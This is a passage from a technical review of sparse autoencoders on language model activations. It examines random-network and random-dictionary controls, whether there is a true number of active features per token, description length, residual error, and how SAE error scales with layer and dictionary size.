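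The SAE latents for the random models responded mostly to particular words. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, one latent fired on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "small". An untrained model with fixed embeddings still gives each token type its own vector, and the residual stream carries that vector through the layers. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000 latents, roughly five for every entry in the model's vocabulary. A latent for one word rarely fires because the word is rare, so an SAE can find a sparse code even if the model has learned nothing.

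The noise control supports this explanation. It used the trained model's weights but gave each occurrence of a word a different vector. The SAEs often reconstructed its activations far less accurately, so trained layers evidently don't make arbitrary input easy for an SAE to encode.

### Does a random network preserve sparsity or create it?

Heap and colleagues examined two possible explanations for sparsity in untrained models. The network might preserve sparse structure already in its input, or it might create such structure. Preservation is easy to show for a single weight matrix. If the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list of sparse feature values and the columns of $D$ are their directions, then

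$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The output has the same feature values as the input, along new directions. If $W$ is random and doesn't reduce the dimension, the output is as sparse as the input.

A ReLU complicates this argument, so they also ran experiments. They generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with five active on average, and passed them through a random two-layer network. They did the same with Gaussian data that had the same mean and standard deviation. They then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs with different sparsity penalties and compared how much variance the SAEs explained at each level of sparsity.

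The sparse inputs were much easier to code than the Gaussian inputs. Passing both through the random network almost closed the gap, because the network's outputs were fairly easy to code whichever input it received. With GloVe word embeddings, the gap between real and Gaussian data was smaller than for the synthetic data, and the random network again made both easier to code.

This suggests that a random network can create sparsity, but covariance is again a plausible alternative explanation. Random weight matrices stretch some directions and shrink others, so even standard Gaussian input produces output with uneven variance. Such data are easier to reconstruct from a few entries, as in the example with 2,304 and 100 dimensions. A Gaussian matched to the covariance of the *outputs* would separate the two explanations, but these controls matched only the inputs' mean and variance. The small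 network also replaces its input, while a transformer adds each layer's output to a residual stream that still contains the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

### Where trained models do differ

The overlap in average scores doesn't mean that training leaves the activations unchanged. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different token types. If a share $q_t$ of the activity falls on type $t$, the entropy in bits is

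$$-\sum_t q_t\log_2 q_t$$

This entropy is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token type and 3 for one that divides its activity equally among eight. In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. But only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and good explanations, such as one in the trained Pythia-6.9B that responded to phrases about economic development.

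In earlier work on chess that Heap and colleagues discuss, SAEs were also much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained transformers than from ones with random weights. This may be because a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data, whereas rare words already give text a sparse structure that matches its meaning.

These results suggest that trained models have more abstract or meaningful features, but not that these features are sparser. A learned feature such as "economic development" may well activate more often than the word latents of an untrained model. Heap and colleagues' TopK SAEs all had the same L0, so a difference in sparsity could show up only in their reconstruction error, which was often similar for trained and untrained models.

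### Random dictionaries

Apparent structure could also come from the learned dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this by preventing parts of SAEs from learning. The SAEs had 73,728 latents and were trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B. One version froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. Another, called soft-frozen, let them move but kept their cosine similarity with those values at 0.8 or higher. A third froze the encoder directions, which largely determine when each latent fires.

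At an L0 of 160, a normal JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 58% for the one with a frozen decoder and 60% for the one with a frozen encoder. Interpretability was almost the same for a normal BatchTopK SAE (0.90) and its soft-frozen version (0.88). At an L0 of 225, a single latent from the SAE with a frozen decoder identified concepts as accurately as one from the normal SAE (both scored 0.70).

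The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it seems, because the latents still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The frozen decoder is the more informative control, and it left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the normal SAE. Learned directions clearly fit the activations better, though some of the gain may come from pointing them where the variance is largest.

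*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) also found that a random dictionary performed worse than a trained one, in this case at matching related items in collections such as libraries of formal mathematics. The two dictionaries had nearly the same average number of active entries (L0), about 123 and 128, but the random one had a median of only 50. Two codes with the same average L0 can therefore differ in how sparse they are on a typical token. In the random dictionary, 11% of entries never fired on the calibration sample.

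An SAE can also produce a sparse code that misses the sparse features in its data. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally rare, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

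The opposite error is also possible. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) used data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, which two latents would naturally describe. An SAE with a large dictionary achieved a lower loss by using many more than two latents, regardless of the sparsity penalty or the amount of data.

### What a convincing test would need

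The sparse codes found for language model activations could therefore reflect sparse features that the model learned, but they could also reflect rare words in the text, uneven variance produced by the architecture, or the flexibility of a large dictionary. No published test on a language model seems to control for all three alternatives.

A good test would be to train SAEs on the activations and on Gaussian data with the same covariance and distribution of lengths, then compare their errors on new data over a range of L0 values, both with and without the first principal component. To rule out word identity, one could subtract each token type's average activation before training the SAEs. Repeating the procedure on an untrained model would control for architecture. If the advantage over the Gaussian control were still larger for the trained model than for the untrained one, word identity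 and architecture would be unlikely explanations.

The test needs checking on data with a known answer. *SynthSAEBench* provides a more realistic case than 1,024 independent features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once, and its features are correlated, hierarchical and unequal in density. Running the test on data with more features, or with more of them active at once, would show when it can no longer distinguish sparse data from Gaussian data.

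Activations could pass all of these comparisons without having features that switch off. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters using a one-dimensional curve in six dimensions. A few latents can describe a point on this curve more accurately than they can describe a point in a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, but the character count is always present within a line of text. To show sparsity in the toy models' sense, researchers would also have to check the readings along each proposed feature's direction. Most readings should form a narrow peak around the inactive value, no wider than the interference expected from other features, with the active values spread out beyond it.

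## Is there a true number of active features per token?

Researchers who train an SAE usually treat its L0 as a free choice between simpler codes and more accurate ones. But the number of features active in the model itself matters a great deal for the theory of superposition. In the earlier estimate for Gemma 2 2B with 10,000 features, 20 equally strong active features rarely cause a false alarm, while 200 cause more false alarms than there are active features.

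Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct L0 and that an SAE trained below it learns the wrong features.

### An SAE with too few active latents

Their main evidence comes from synthetic activations with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. The features have unequal densities and random correlations, and an average of 11 are active per input, so the true L0 is 11. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. With an L0 of 18, it mixed some features together but still learned many correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features.

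The training objective rewards these mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the correct directions and limited it to 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. An SAE with the correct dictionary has to leave out about six active features on a typical input, whereas a mixed latent can reconstruct part of a missing feature along with the one it mainly represents. This is a form of feature hedging caused by too few active latents, even though the dictionary is large enough.

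They consider two features and an SAE that can activate only one latent per input. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second on another 40%. If each latent represents one feature, the SAE misses the second feature whenever both occur, which gives an expected error of 0.4. Turning the first latent partly towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.154. Their calculation leaves out a better solution, which is to point the second latent along the sum of the two features. Each input then needs only one latent and the error is zero, much as when a "dog" latent absorbs the "animal" direction.

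They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum when L0 is too low. Suppose latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is active but unrepresented. Turning latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error on those inputs by about $2\varepsilon\,m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough turn always lowers the total error.

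The proof slightly overestimates how much latents mix features. Because strengths are positive, it implies that latents should mix in a positive amount of other features even when the features are independent. In experiments with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the proof leaves out the SAE's bias. The bias removes the benefit of mixing independent features, as in the earlier hedging example.

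Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after L0 is raised. Many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11, but the SAE found the correct features when L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11.

### Better reconstruction from a worse dictionary

Researchers usually compare new SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they prefer the design with the lower curve. In the synthetic data, the correct dictionary has a higher error than the trained SAEs whenever L0 is below 11. A researcher who did not know the true features would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

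These plots are misleading only below the true L0, so the problem is serious if the true L0 is large. Luo and colleagues compared temporal SAEs with ordinary ones at about 20 active latents per token, and Bussmann and colleagues reported results for Matryoshka SAEs at 40. If the true L0 is near 200, a small advantage in reconstruction at these settings could come from mixing features together more effectively.

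### Looking for the elbow

In a real model, nobody knows the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the SAE's decoder. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions become more similar. The measure is the mean absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert$$

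In the synthetic data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11. Reducing the space to 40 dimensions, which forced the 50 features to overlap, kept the minimum close to 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave much the same curve. Their L0 also settled near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, which suggests that this kind of SAE can partly find the right value by itself.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, varying L0. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near this elbow also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. This agreement matters because the probing tasks use human labels rather than decoder geometry.

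The curves are less clear above the elbow. Llama's had a definite minimum, but Gemma's minimum fell within a long, shallow stretch. At layer 12 of Gemma, it was at about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using the measure alongside other tests, to rule out values that are clearly too low.

Most published SAEs would fail this test. In a survey of SAEs on the website Neuronpedia, most had an L0 below 100.

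### Where does a feature stop being active?

The synthetic data have a true L0 because each feature is either exactly zero or active with a strength drawn around a typical value. Counting active features is less meaningful if strengths fall off gradually.

Suppose a token's largest coefficient is 1, the second is 1/2, the third is 1/3, and so on. Then ten coefficients are at least a tenth of the largest, and a hundred are at least a hundredth of it.

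| Coefficients counted | Smallest one counted | Share of total squared size | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 94.2% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99.4% | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 7.5 |

The coefficients have no natural cutoff. The first ten hold 94% of the total squared size, so an SAE with an L0 of 10 would look quite accurate, but getting the error below 1% would take 61. Weighting features by strength, as Deng and colleagues do with their average coefficient norm, doesn't give a definite number either, because the sum in the last column keeps growing.

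The number of features we count as active hardly affects interference in this example, because interference depends on the sum of the squared coefficients, which never exceeds 1.65 however many we include. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation of the interference would be about 0.03, compared with 0.29 for 200 features of strength 1. To estimate interference, we would need to know the distribution of strengths more than the L0.

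Earlier results suggest that Gemma's activations have a long tail of weak components. Korznikov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAE had eight times as many active latents as Luo and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE (160 compared with 20), but its unexplained variance was still more than half that of the BatchTopK SAE. The SAEs also differed in design and size, so this is only a rough comparison.

### One Einstein or several features?

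Even with a clear threshold, the count depends on what we treat as one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it divides into smaller ones). A true L0 would be easy to define for such a set, but the paper argues that SAEs of different sizes do not converge on a canonical set.

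To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. Some latents lowered the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. Other latents raised the error because they duplicated something the smaller SAE already represented, so they had to replace the latents that represented it.

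One way to test whether an SAE's latents are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on their decoder directions. For a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

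A mention of Einstein can therefore count as one active feature or as half a dozen. The SAE with 49,152 latents had an L0 of 42. If each of the 42 active latents stood for four simpler features and none overlapped, the same tokens would have about 170 active features. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the simpler features don't fully account for the Einstein latent. Some of the remainder could be specific to Einstein, in which case a faithful list would need to include an Einstein feature as well as the simpler ones.

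Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs also show how L0 and dictionary size interact. They trained all of them with the same sparsity penalty.

| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The L0 levels off at about 43. In stitching, adding latents with new information raises the L0, while swapping in more specialised versions of old latents lowers it on average. The L0 could be stable simply because these effects cancel at this penalty, so 43 may not be the true number of active features per token.

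Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that the right L0 depends on dictionary size. When they gave the SAE only 25 latents for the 50 synthetic features, they expected it to learn the 25 most common ones, of which 7.6 are active on average. The minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$ moved from 11 to about 7.6, as they predicted. By their reasoning, an elbow at 200 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents measures how many of the features that the dictionary can learn are active. The total number of active features in the model could be larger.

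How much larger depends on the rare features. Suppose that the feature of rank $r$ has density $32/(r+64)$, a version of Zipf's law in which the most common feature has a density of 49%. Then an average token activates about 133 of the 4,096 most common features, 200 of the top 32,768, and 309 of the top million. If real densities are similar, the elbow should move noticeably with dictionary size.

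### The shortest description

Another way to choose the L0 is to ask which code describes the activations in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a method for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the message must state which of the $D$ latents it is and how strongly it fires. If a strength takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most about

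$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

For a GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activation values at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible 128-token text, so that only one latent is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. An intermediate L0 still gives the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE, because it reconstructs only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

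The best features by description length can differ from the best features by L0. For example, if two features each have a density of 5%, an SAE can use one latent for each, or add a third latent for their combination so that only one latent fires at a time.

| Correlation | Code | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two latents | 0.100 | 0.573 |
| 0 | Three latents | 0.098 | 0.577 |
| 0.5 | Two latents | 0.100 | 0.573 |
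| 0.5 | Three latents | 0.074 | 0.499 |

The code with three latents always has the lower L0, but its description is shorter only when the features are correlated. Description length therefore gives a reason to keep latents for combinations that recur and avoid latents for accidental ones.

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran the full procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared SAEs that differed in size but had the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned something close to whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes.

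Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal error. The answer also depends on how much error one tolerates. In the example with coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, tolerating 5% error requires 12 coefficients, and tolerating 1% requires 61.

The formula also tends to favour a low L0. With 32,768 latents and 7 bits per strength, an L0 of 200 takes 4,400 bits. An SAE with an L0 of 100 and the same error would have a shorter description unless it needed more than about 137 billion latents. The formula ignores the bits needed to send the decoder, which would rule out such a large dictionary in practice. Even so, description length gives no support to an L0 of 200 in particular.

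### The error that more latents don't remove

If a token has more active features than an SAE allows, some of the error should remain however large the dictionary is. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found error like this in Gemma 2. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the activation vector. Across SAEs, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error. They call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

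In middle layers, wider SAEs with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. SAEs with a higher L0 had less nonlinear error. Using a slower search to choose the active latents, with the dictionary and L0 fixed, reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a poor encoder is not its main cause.

To explain this, Engels and colleagues describe an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense part:

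$$x=\sum_i w_i\,y_i+\text{Dense}(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength. The SAE's error then comes from features missing from the dictionary, the dense part, and mistakes the SAE introduces in the features it does represent. They suspect these mistakes cause most of the nonlinear error. When they added artificial noise of each kind to an SAE's own reconstructions, their estimates tracked the right source, with correlations of 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced mistakes. The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it depends on some structure in the SAE's directions.

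This fits the argument that an L0 of 60, the value in their main comparison, is too low. An SAE that mixes correlated features makes errors that more active latents can fix but a wider dictionary can't. But a long tail of weak features would also leave an error that depends more on L0 than on width. And if part of the activations is truly dense, a sparse code will keep improving as L0 rises, with no natural stopping point. A true L0 would more specifically predict that nonlinear error stops falling once L0 passes the elbow.

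### Does the elbow belong to the model or the SAE?

There is fairly good evidence that many SAEs have too low an L0. Decoder similarity and probing accuracy both get worse below an L0 of about 200, in two models and with two kinds of SAE, and the synthetic experiments explain why. It is much less clear that about 200 features per token are active in the model.

Low decoder similarity doesn't show that the latents are correct. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a $c_{\text{dec}}$ of about 0.017, so the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained with a frozen random decoder would have a very low $c_{\text{dec}}$ at any L0. Real features may also have similar directions, as "dog" and "animal" do if they share a component, so the correct dictionary may not have the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

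The measure is also insensitive to weak mixing. If two latents each contain a share $\gamma$ of the same feature, their cosine similarity rises by about $\gamma^2$. A share of 0.1 in every latent would raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ by only about a tenth above its level for random directions. The curve can look flat while the latents are still slightly wrong, so the elbow better indicates where mixing becomes severe than where it begins.

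Probing accuracy is a more independent check, but it also depends on the SAE. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that scoring latents by cosine similarity instead of the usual inner product raised the accuracy of the best single latent from 0.67 to 0.81 on eight probing datasets, at the same L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments, JumpReLU SAEs kept much more of their probing accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs. So a peak near 200 may partly reflect where a particular encoder works best.

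At an L0 of 750, they found signs that a BatchTopK SAE was too dense for some latents and too sparse for others. They point out that there is no reason for all latents to share one firing threshold, so there is probably a range of suitable L0 values. That range is a property of the SAE, and it would exist even if the model had an exact number of active features per token.

If SAEs found the true features at the right L0, SAEs trained from different random starting points should also agree most at that L0. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that agreement fell as L0 increased, for SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on MLP outputs in Pythia-160M. This counts somewhat against a true L0, unless the right value for that model is at or below the bottom of the tested range. Nobody seems to have checked whether agreement peaks at some L0 in the Gemma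 and Llama SAEs that have the elbow.

The most useful next experiment would look for an elbow in data that have no true L0. One could train the same SAEs on synthetic activations whose coefficients fall off as 1/rank, or on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. If $c_{\text{dec}}$ still rose sharply below about 200, the elbow would come from the SAE and the covariance of the data. If the elbow disappeared, sparse features in the model would be a much more likely cause.

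Repeating the sweep with dictionaries of 4,000 to a million latents would show whether the elbow settles at one value or keeps rising as larger dictionaries capture rarer features. A single average may hide large differences between tokens. Activations seem to vary in more dimensions later in a passage, so it would be worth finding the elbow separately for early and late tokens.

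## How do density and feature count change with layer and model size?

The elbow near an L0 of 200 came from a few layers of two small models. Other layers and larger models might have more active features per token, more features in total, or both. No method counts features directly, so researchers compare layers and models by other quantities, which are easy to confuse.

### Four ways to count

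The main quantities are the L0 an SAE needs to reach a given accuracy, the number of dense latents, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, and the number of distinct latents a dictionary can hold before further ones add nothing new.

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a different answer for almost every one of them, although it is a single variable.

| Quantity | Result for the character count | What it can show | What it can't show |
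|---|---|---|---|
| L0 at a fixed error | Usually 2 | How compactly one dictionary describes a token | How many features are active |
| Dense latents | 10, if all counts are equally common | Which directions the model uses often | How many variables lie behind them |
| Dimension | 1 along the curve, 6 for the space that contains it | How many ways the activations vary | How many features share those dimensions |
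| Useful latents | 10 | How finely a dictionary can divide the data | Whether each latent is a separate feature |

Dimension is an especially poor count of features under superposition, because it can never exceed the model's width.

### Sparse or dense in the last layers?

Deng and colleagues applied their normalised loss to every layer of four small BERT models, using Wikipedia abstracts. Sparsity was highest in the token embeddings, decreased with depth, and increased again in the last layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect many higher-level features, and that the last layers keep mainly what is needed for prediction.

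GPT-2 small has a similar profile by a different measure. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, SAEs with 32 active latents out of 32,768 had the lowest error in early layers. The error rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. Because L0 and dictionary size were the same for every layer, this is a fair comparison of how easy the layers are to code. It doesn't show why some layers are easier, since a layer that concentrates its variance in fewer directions is also easier to code.

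Sun and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in Gemma 2 2B. They measured the share of latents with densities above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% in each of its 26 layers. At all four thresholds, the share was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. In layers 0 to 4, it fluctuated from layer to layer at the two lower thresholds but not at the higher ones. Sun and colleagues attribute these fluctuations, which came mostly from latents related to parts of speech, to chance differences between SAE training runs.

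A layer can have more dense latents than another and still be sparser overall. Suppose a middle layer has 50 latents with 20% density, and its other latents contribute an average of 60 active latents per token. Its L0 is 10 + 60 = 70. If the last layer has 100 latents with 20% density but its other latents contribute only 30, its L0 is 20 + 30 = 50.

The models also perform different tasks, which matters in their last layers. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while Gemma predicts the next token. Many of the dense latents in Gemma's last layers, such as the alphabet and nullspace latents, adjust the scores for that token. Running both measurements on every layer of one model would show how far their results diverge.

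Sun and colleagues also asked whether different layers use the same dense directions. For each pair of layers, they calculated the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by each layer's latents with densities above 20%. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any in the other. The next is the smallest among directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. A median angle near 0° means the subspaces largely coincide.

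Layers 0 to 4 shared one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 shared another, while the last few layers differed clearly from the earlier ones. The changes between layers are more informative than the sharing, since neighbouring layers are expected to share some directions when each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place. Between layers 5 and 10, the number of dense latents hardly changes but their directions do, so a stable count doesn't mean that the latents represent the same things.

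### Layer profiles from public SAEs

Researchers choose the L0 of most published SAEs, which limits what it can show about differences between layers. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained several SAEs per layer with different sparsity penalties, so each layer has a range of L0 values. Researchers often use the "canonical" versions, which have an average L0 close to 100 according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A plot of their L0 against depth would be nearly flat by construction.

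The transcoders for Gemma 2 2B in the same paper had to be picked by hand. In the first ten layers, their L0 ranges from 115 at layer 0 to 70 at layer 7. The downward drift in these values reflects which checkpoints were available and which were selected.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set a target L0 of 80 or 160 for every layer of two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, so only the quality of the reconstruction could vary. They replaced the activations of Qwen3-1.7B with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In the residual stream, the effect was small at layers 0 and 1, much larger at layers 2 to 4, and then gradually smaller through layer 27.

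He et al. suggest that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage where features mix more. They saw the same pattern in the outputs of the MLP layers, which supports the idea that the cause is in the model. In GPT-2 small, however, the damage increased from layer to layer, even where the reconstruction error fell. The damage also depends on what happens after the reconstruction. Later layers can amplify or correct an error made at layer 3, while an error at the last layer directly affects the prediction. So neither profile is good evidence of how many features are active.

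Problems in SAE training can also be mistaken for a property of a layer. At the attention output of layer 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, the SAEs with about 65,000 latents explained unusually little variance, unlike those with 16,000. A larger SAE could have the same latents as the smaller one and leave the rest unused, so the lower explained variance must come from training.

Lubana and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises through a text, so a comparison of layers has to use tokens at the same position. Large shared components can also distort intrinsic dimension. In GPT-2 small, the first token's residual stream vector is more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, except in the earliest layers and the last one. A dimension calculated from the variance of all tokens could therefore be low in the middle layers and higher at both ends, regardless of the other tokens' features.

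OpenAI's SAEs used the same number of active latents on every token, and in 64-token texts their reconstruction error was higher on later tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that later tokens have more features, but the error would also be higher if their activations were spread over more directions.

### How error falls as dictionaries grow

Most work on dictionary size starts from the scaling laws in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. OpenAI trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. For $n$ latents with $k$ active, the fitted error is

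$$L(n,k)=e^{\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\ln n}+e^{\zeta+\eta\ln k}$$

An error of 1 is as bad as always guessing the average activation. For $k=32$, the fitted constants give

$$L(n,32)\approx1.49\,n^{-0.16}+0.20$$

The term with $n$ shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the constant does not. The table shows the errors predicted by the full formula.

| Latents | 8 active | 32 active | 128 active |
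|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 53% | 42% | 34% |
| 1,048,576 | 47% | 36% | 28% |
| 16,777,216 | 41% | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 22% | 20% | 18% |

The row for 16 million latents is an extrapolation, because OpenAI lacked the computing power to train its SAE of that size to convergence.

By the same formula, L0 at a fixed error depends on dictionary size, so it is not a property of the model. To reach an error of 36%, an SAE needs about 88 active latents with a dictionary of 131,072, 32 with a dictionary of a million, or 14 with a dictionary of 16 million. A larger dictionary has more specialised latents, each of which replaces several general ones.

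The fitted curves show no dictionary size at which the error abruptly stops falling, as we might expect if a model had exactly a million features and the dictionary contained them all. The curves do approach a nonzero minimum error, but that minimum can't be literally correct, since a large enough dictionary could include a latent for every possible activation. OpenAI's explanation is that the activations have components with different amounts of structure, and that enlarging the dictionary reduces the error very slowly on the least structured ones.

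As a test, the researchers trained SAEs on Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small, which has the same width. Doubling the dictionary therefore reduces the error by about 3% for the noise and 16% for the model. This shows that GPT-2's activations have some structure, but it may be only their uneven variance. Suppose that Gaussian data spread evenly over $D$ dimensions, and that we code them by matching and subtracting. Each step removes a share of about $(2\ln n)/D$ of what remains, which leaves an error of roughly

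$$n^{-2k/D}$$

The trained SAEs improved about half as fast as this estimate. If their exponent is also inversely proportional to $D$, Gaussian noise confined to about 120 dimensions would match the exponent for GPT-2.

Error also follows slow power laws outside language model activations. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs with 16 active latents on embeddings of scientific abstracts, and their error fell as $n^{-0.12}$ for astronomy and $n^{-0.13}$ for computer science.

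OpenAI's law holds only when $k$ is small compared with the model's width. In GPT-2 small, SAEs with $k$ = 512 active latents learned many dense latents, and the error depended much less on dictionary size. The number of dense latents therefore depends partly on the chosen L0. This complicates comparisons between models, since an L0 of 100 is 13% of GPT-2 small's width but only 4% of Gemma 2 2B's.

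The logarithms of the latents' densities roughly followed a bell curve, which is some support for the log-normal alternative to Zipf's law.

Too little training could also make large SAEs appear to find few new features. OpenAI found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. By that rule, an SAE with 64 times as many latents needs 12 to 15 times as many tokens. Gemma Scope's SAEs with a million latents were trained on only four times as many tokens as those with 16,000. Unless the small SAEs trained for much longer than necessary, the large ones may be further from convergence.

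### Are the extra latents distinct?

The extra latents in a larger dictionary can also divide up features it already represents. Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of this at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by finding each latent's nearest neighbour in direction. If 32 latents were evenly spaced around a circle, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the next.

Latents had closer neighbours than random directions would, but only 10 to 100 latents in some of the SAEs had a neighbour with similarity above 0.97. In the SAE examined more closely, which had 262,000 latents, all of those neighbours were dead. This is fairly good evidence against latents finely tiling circles and other simple curves, but weaker evidence against tiling in more dimensions, where many latents can cover a surface without being so close together.

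In the image model Inception-v1, a substantial share of latents had very close neighbours. These neighbours may be duplicates, since the L1 penalty used there does little to prevent duplication.

Tests on artificial data don't settle the question. For hollow spheres of higher dimension, the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of only about 0.05, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 from the simple rule $\beta=2/D$. That rule covers only the reconstruction error, while the measured loss also includes the sparsity penalty. With $\beta$ this low, tiling would dominate if $\alpha$ were above 0.05. But when the points also vary in strength, tiling stops and the loss levels off at only about two latents per dimension.

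Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate $\alpha$ from the densities of Gemma Scope latents. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the slope was −0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with 32,000, which they take to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, their model has $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so these slopes imply $\alpha$ values of −0.26 and −0.43. A negative $\alpha$ can't hold over a long list of features, because the total number active per token would grow without limit as the list got longer. The slope probably becomes steeper for rarer features, as it would under a log-normal.

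### Do larger models have more features?

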